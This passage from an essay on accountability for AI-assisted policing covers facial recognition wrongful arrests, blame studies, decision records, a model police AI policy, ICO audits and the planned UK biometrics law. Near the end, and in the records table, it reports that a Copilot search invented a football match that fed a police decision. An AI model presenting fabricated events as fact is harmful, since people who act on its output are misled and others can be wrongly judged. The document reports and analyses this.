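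Suppose a patrol officer gets a live alert, compares two very similar faces and handcuffs a man who turns out to be innocent. She acted reasonably, the developer could not have known that these two strangers looked alike, and her commander was not there, so nobody seems to be responsible.

But this differs from the cases that worried Matthias and Sparrow. A person made the stop, the software doesn't normally retrain itself on the street, and somebody has measured how often it is wrong. The commander can't predict which passer-by the cameras will wrongly flag, but at the Met's recent false-alert rate, he can expect about ten false alerts if they scan three million faces. He accepted that risk when he approved the threshold and the watchlist, and whoever bought the system accepted it too. Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) defends the general idea that a superior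 can be responsible because he is in command.

Holding commanders and buyers responsible as well closes most of the gap in moral responsibility, at least where the error rate is known. The gap is harder to close if the vendor withheld its test results, or if a police force linked several tools and nobody could estimate their combined errors. The buyer is then at fault for taking on a system that nobody could assess, but this falls short of being at fault for a particular wrongful arrest.

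Someone can be morally responsible for a wrong decision even when no one is legally responsible, because in England a commander's badly chosen threshold doesn't make an arrest unlawful if the arresting officer acted reasonably.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite failure in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The pilots took much of the blame, although the autopilot had disconnected and left them in a situation they had little practice handling.

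The patrol officer could easily end up in this position. Her force can say that its policy never required a stop, so the decision was hers. But the policy created an expectation that she would act, and she had perhaps half a minute. Blaming her is fair if she missed an obvious difference, such as a 20-year age gap. If the two men looked alike, she is taking the blame for choices about the threshold and the watchlist.

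The outcomes so far only partly support Elish's idea. American law steers claimants towards the nearest officer because suing the city is harder, and Oliver ended up as the only defendant in Woodruff's case. But Oliver won, and if she had lost, Detroit would probably have paid. In the West Midlands, the chief constable lost his job. The Fargo detectives were not in a crumple zone either, since they had time to ask which image West Fargo had searched.

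Both failures can happen after the same arrest. Newspapers may blame the officer by name while a court decides that nobody owes the man compensation.

### Does AI help police avoid accountability?

Vagle, an American law professor, argues that AI can let police avoid responsibility for wrong decisions, whether or not they intend it to. In Vagle's account, AI systems obscure how they reach their results and present a single answer, which discourages further searching. Officers then tend to trust that answer over their own judgement. When it proves wrong, they can blame a tool that has no agency and that nobody can inspect. Vagle calls this an "accountability sink" and thinks it outweighs most of the benefits that automation might bring to accountability.

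The main example, the arrest of Angela Lipps, is a poor fit. Fargo's detectives had misunderstood which image another department had searched, an error anyone could understand without knowing how the software works. Vagle instead attributes the arrest entirely to a software error that police could not have investigated. Police did spread the responsibility, but to a partner agency, a prosecutor and a judge.

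Woodruff's case fits better, but the reasoning that nobody could explain was the investigator's, not the algorithm's. Oliver's main protections, a signed warrant and the high standard for proving recklessness, would have applied equally if the lead had come from an anonymous caller.

The footnote on immunity in that ruling is the best evidence for Vagle's view. The newness of the technology would probably have protected Oliver from liability, because no court had yet warned officers about relying on face searches. That protection should weaken as rulings like the Kentucky one accumulate, but a force that keeps buying new kinds of tool could stay ahead of the case law for a long time.

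### Whom the public blames

Officers may worry more about public blame than about lawsuits. If people would blame an officer more for rejecting the software's advice than for following it, she has a reason to follow it even when she doubts it.

Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy tested this idea with judges in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024). In two survey experiments on representative American samples, they found that participants did not generally blame a judge more or less for agreeing with an algorithm. The effect of an algorithm's advice also did not differ significantly from that of advice from other sources. But participants who thought a judge was abdicating responsibility by following the algorithm blamed the judge more.

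An experiment on medical advice had a different result. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and then harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged a doctor who accepted the advice less harshly than one who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor.

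*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, examined how people assign blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. When only one made an error, people mostly blamed that one, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the person. An officer who confirms an AI system's wrong match is in much the same position as that driver, which suggests that the public might put most of the blame on her.

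These experiments were very different from police work. Participants read short invented stories, and none of the three studies was about an arrest. An officer deciding whether to ignore an alert may also think less about the public than about her sergeant, who would question her if she let a wanted man go.

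## Records, audits and outside regulators

A complaint or lawsuit can test a decision only if someone recorded how it was made. Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit never produced the investigator's reasons for choosing her. Auditors and regulators need the same records, but they can examine a force's ordinary work before anyone complains.

### What a usable record contains

The table lists what a record of an AI-assisted decision should contain, the question each entry answers, and a case in which police or the people affected lacked that information.

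| Entry | Question it answers | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, version and settings | How often is this software wrong at this threshold? | Francisco Arteaga's lawyers had to appeal to get error rates |
| Input | What did the software search with? | Fargo detectives were mistaken about which image West Fargo had used |
| Output as the officer saw it | How strong did the match look, and who else was on the list? | Nothing in the West Midlands report showed that Copilot had supplied the West Ham match |
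| Who reviewed it, and for how long | Could this person have checked it properly? | Maryland police were not told who had run the search that named Kimberlee Williams |
| What else the reviewer knew, and when | Was there independent evidence before the arrest? | Officers in Oregon cited information they had obtained afterwards |
| The decision and the reasons for it | Why this person, and why an arrest? | Nobody explained the choice of Woodruff |
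| Who was told, including corrections | Did everyone who acted know the output's limits? | A Maryland principal did not know that a gun alert had been cancelled |

Software can fill in the first three entries automatically. It should save the actual list, because rerunning the search a year later, with a newer algorithm and more photographs in the database, may well produce different names.

Only the officer can supply the reasons for a decision. An entry such as "Match reviewed and confirmed" is nearly useless to a court. A more useful entry would be "Chose candidate 3 for the scar above his left eye; his car was outside the shop at 21:10; employer could not say whether he was at work." This gives a defence lawyer three claims to check and shows that the detective looked for something other than a resemblance. A supervisor can test an entry by asking whether it would read the same for a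 different suspect. If it would, the officer probably pasted it.

An officer who gets a live alert has no time to write a record before the person walks away. The system can save both pictures, the score and the time, and she can add her reasons after the stop. She should also record the alerts she rejects. If a force keeps only the matches that led to arrests, nobody can work out how often its officers catch a mistake or dismiss a good lead.

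British law has moved in the other direction. The Data Protection Act 2018 originally required police systems to log the justification whenever someone consulted or disclosed personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that requirement but still requires systems to log the date, the time and, where possible, the person's identity. The government reasoned that an officer who looked someone up improperly was unlikely to record the real reason. That is probably true, but a written reason is most useful for testing the judgement of honest officers.

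### A worked policy

*Police AI Policies*, published by the Policing Project at New York University's law school, sets out ten model provisions for American police departments. They cover AI that police use to investigate crime, respond to it or write investigative records, but not software for scheduling or correcting grammar.

Suppose a department has adopted all ten and uses face search to find a shoplifter. Its Chief AI Officer, who may be an existing employee, has already reviewed the evidence on whether the tool works and how it might affect civil rights, and has arranged training. A public inventory, updated yearly, lists the tool's vendor, functions, data and authorised purposes. The department has written criteria for whose photographs the system may search and whether the detective needs reasonable suspicion first. It must also set the shortest practicable period for keeping the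 data.

A detective may not target anyone because of race or religion, unless the trait is part of a specific suspect description. The department needs a sound, non-discriminatory reason for choosing where to deploy a tool. It may share data with a neighbouring department only after the two agree in writing how the data may be used, unless someone's life or safety is at risk.

If a case leads to a prosecution, the police must name the AI system in a police report and briefly describe its role. If software drafted a report, the officer must disclose that in the report and certify that she reviewed it for accuracy. The Chief AI Officer or a deputy audits the system's logs once a year. Violations are referred to internal affairs or the head of the department, and the penalties include dismissal.

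The disclosure rule is probably the most valuable, because prosecutors and defence lawyers often can't tell that a lead came from software. But "a brief description" would not have to include the probe image, the other candidates or the investigator's reasons, so a lawyer in Woodruff's position would learn of the search but still have to press for the details. A man released without charge would receive no disclosure under this rule. He could take a grievance to the Chief AI Officer, who must respond to people who believe an AI system has harmed them, but only if he suspected that a system was involved. The Chief AI Officer also works for the department and may have approved the tool.

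The rule on keeping data for the shortest practicable time protects privacy but could destroy evidence. In England, people usually have six years to sue for false imprisonment. A force could quickly delete photographs of uninvolved people but keep the record of a search that led to an arrest until those six years have passed. The model policy lets a department make this distinction but doesn't require it.

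None of the ten provisions requires a person to make the final decision or police to corroborate a match before an arrest. Training must cover how to verify outputs "if applicable", and departments can write separate policies for face recognition. The provisions are meant as a baseline, but a department could follow all of them and still arrest people based only on a face recognition match.

### What the Information Commissioner's audits found

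In 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, carried out its first audit of police facial recognition, covering South Wales and Gwent police. The findings were largely favourable. Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reports that trained staff checked the outputs and that the forces made no solely automated decisions. Computer Weekly noted that the published summary gave each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective searches, but left out the recommendation itself.

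The ICO published wider findings in August 2026, covering five forces in England and Wales. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, reports that the auditors made 107 recommendations and that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO named five areas for improvement:

- senior oversight, accountability and training
- staff's understanding of their own roles and responsibilities
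- records of what personal information forces use, where it comes from and who receives it
- the sources of images for retrospective searches, and how long forces keep them
- checks on accuracy, and steps to reduce bias

Unclear leadership, unclear user roles and missing records directly affect accountability. If senior officers aren't clearly in charge of an AI system and its users aren't sure what their job is, a constable and a commander can each believe that the other is checking it. Without records, nobody can find out later whether either of them did.

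The forces did better on live than on retrospective facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This is unsurprising, since a live deployment is a planned public event with written authorisation, whereas a detective can run a retrospective search at her desk. Police inspectors also found that November that some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

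The total of 107 recommendations is hard to interpret. It averages about 21 per force, but one recommendation might be for a new database and another for a corrected form. A force that accepts a recommendation also hasn't necessarily carried it out. Because these were data protection audits, they can establish that a trained person reviews each match, but not how many wrong matches that person approves.

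A regulator can also miss a problem because nobody reports it. Police chiefs knew by September 2024 that the algorithm in the Police National Database was biased. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the regulator learned of the bias in the last week of November 2025, more than a year later. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies throughout.

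The ICO can carry out compulsory audits, fine a police force and order it to stop processing data. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*, reports that in October the ICO issued the Metropolitan Police with a reprimand (a formal criticism) and an enforcement notice (a binding order) over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for reporting retail crime. The case shows that the regulator will use compulsory powers against the country's largest force, though it has not yet done so over an officer's decision to trust a match.

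### The planned British statute

In November 2026 the British government said it would give police use of biometrics a basis in statute. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for the bodies that use these technologies, and one independent oversight body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The new body will take over and expand the work of existing overseers. An earlier version of the plan named two of them, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The commissioner's biometrics role had recently been vacant for almost a year, according to the same article, and merging the offices won't help much if ministers leave the new one vacant too.

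EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the rules will go into the Police Reform Bill and apply in England and Wales. They will cover police and other public bodies that use biometrics for law enforcement or some kinds of safeguarding. Ministers will also write a code of practice that all forces must follow, in consultation with the new regulator. Forces' tools will need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, sex and race.

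According to the Home Office, the law will also require facial recognition to be proportionate and "intelligence led", so that police use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. If Parliament words this loosely, a force might meet the requirement without any specific intelligence, because wanted people could be in almost any busy part of London.

In extreme cases, the new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules from using the technology. Requiring a judge's approval protects forces from a hasty regulator but takes time and money. On this description, the watchdog would have a weaker power than the ICO, which can already order a force to stop processing data without going to court first, though the force can appeal. The bill may give the watchdog other powers that the announcement did not mention.

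The announcement says almost nothing about human review. Only Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, mentions a human decision in it, and he expects "a real police officer" to make the final one. A law requiring this would change little, because police forces already say that officers make the final decision. A rule requiring officers to have independent evidence before an arrest, like the one Detroit accepted, would change more.

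The statute also seems likely to leave out much of the AI that police use. It covers biometrics and similar surveillance technologies, though Parliament could add others later. It may not cover a risk score built from arrest records or a case summary drafted by a chatbot.

William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists questions that the plan leaves open. He asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. He also asks which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code. The choice matters because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an Act. As of 17 November, he was still waiting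 to see the bill.

### Police.AI

The government has also set up Police.AI, a national centre for AI in policing, which launched in June 2026 under Alex Murray. Ministers have promised about £115 million over three years for the centre and the wider development, testing and rollout of police AI. They also want a public registry of the tools that forces use across the country, similar to the Policing Project's inventory for one department.

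Police.AI appears to have no legal power to make a force adopt or drop a tool. Chief constables still make that choice, and one who ignored the centre's advice would apparently break no law. The centre influences forces through money, expertise and advice. This influence can be considerable, because a small force that can't afford to test a language model itself will probably rely on the centre's assessment.

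The centre also builds its own tools, such as the software for preparing case files that it plans to roll out in 2027. It may well test them conscientiously, but police run the centre and it needs its products to succeed. It is therefore not functionally independent of the police and can't do the new regulator's job.

### Whether police should wait for the law

Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament legislates. The force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, plans to use more of it, along with AI that analyses security camera footage, SC Media reports. After the High Court upheld the force's policy in April, Rowley said the ruling confirmed that the force was lawfully using modern technology to "keep pace with the evolving threats we face", according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

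There is a good practical argument for his position. The government took years just to promise a bill on facial recognition, and if police needed a separate statute for every tool, they would always be using old tools. The delay would harm some victims. Police also already have to comply with the law of arrest, human rights, equality and data protection, and courts have enforced these.

In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the civil liberties group Liberty asks for a single framework that lists the permitted purposes, requires independent authorisation and sets up a properly funded regulator. Independent authorisation would be a large change for London, where one of the force's own officers approves each deployment. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that other digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list in June of what they called the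 "minimum, necessary" protections. Webster, the government-appointed Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, takes a similar view of voluntary rules, arguing in *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* that self-regulation cannot be relied on to safeguard human rights.

A framework that Parliament can extend to new tools largely answers the objection that each tool would need its own law. The remaining disagreement is about what police may do until that framework is in place. In July the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a parliamentary committee that the details of the bill were still being worked out, according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. Meanwhile, the government is paying to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. Once a regulator exists, it will have to decide whether to restrict equipment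 that forces have already bought and rely on, which is much harder than refusing permission at the start.

### Has oversight changed any decisions?

Essex Police are the clearest recent example of a British force pausing its use of live facial recognition, but outside auditors didn't cause the pause. The force had used it 77 times, most recently on 26 August 2025, and had paused by the time the ICO's auditors arrived that November, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that Essex had identified potential risks of inaccuracy and bias. At least one evaluation found no statistically significant differences by sex or ethnicity, although the system recognised 94% of Black men on the watchlist and 86% of white men. The prospect of an audit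 may have encouraged the force to look for these risks, but nobody can tell from the dates.

Testing has also had an effect, though a slow one. The Home Office says that in 2027 forces can begin to introduce a new retrospective search algorithm, which independent tests found to be highly accurate and without bias. But police chiefs did not need approval from any outside body when they decided in 2024 to drop the stricter threshold for the old algorithm.

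Local bodies have different powers. English panels, such as the scrutiny panel in Cambridgeshire, can question and advise a force, but the chief constable makes the decision. Public advice can still influence a force. In 2020 the data ethics committee in the West Midlands unanimously rejected a proposal to continue developing a tool meant to predict who would commit gun and knife crime, and police never used it. The developers had already found a coding error that made the tool much less accurate than they had believed, so they might have abandoned it anyway.

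Toronto's civilian police board has more authority. Its 2022 policy requires the police service to get the board's approval before using AI classed as high or moderate risk. The policy bans extreme-risk uses, including any in which police take action with serious consequences for someone before a qualified person has evaluated the AI's recommendation. The approval requirement is close to what Green recommends, because an outside body decides before the tool is in use. There seems to be no well-known case of the board rejecting a tool. The police may be filtering out weak proposals before they reach the board, or the board may be approving everything it receives.

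In both Toronto and the West Midlands, officers have also used AI that their overseers knew nothing about. Toronto wrote its policy after officers had tried Clearview AI without the knowledge of their chief, who ordered them to stop when he found out. The West Midlands committee had been reviewing data projects for years when someone ran the Copilot search that produced the invented football match. That search was apparently unauthorised, so nobody had asked the committee to review it.
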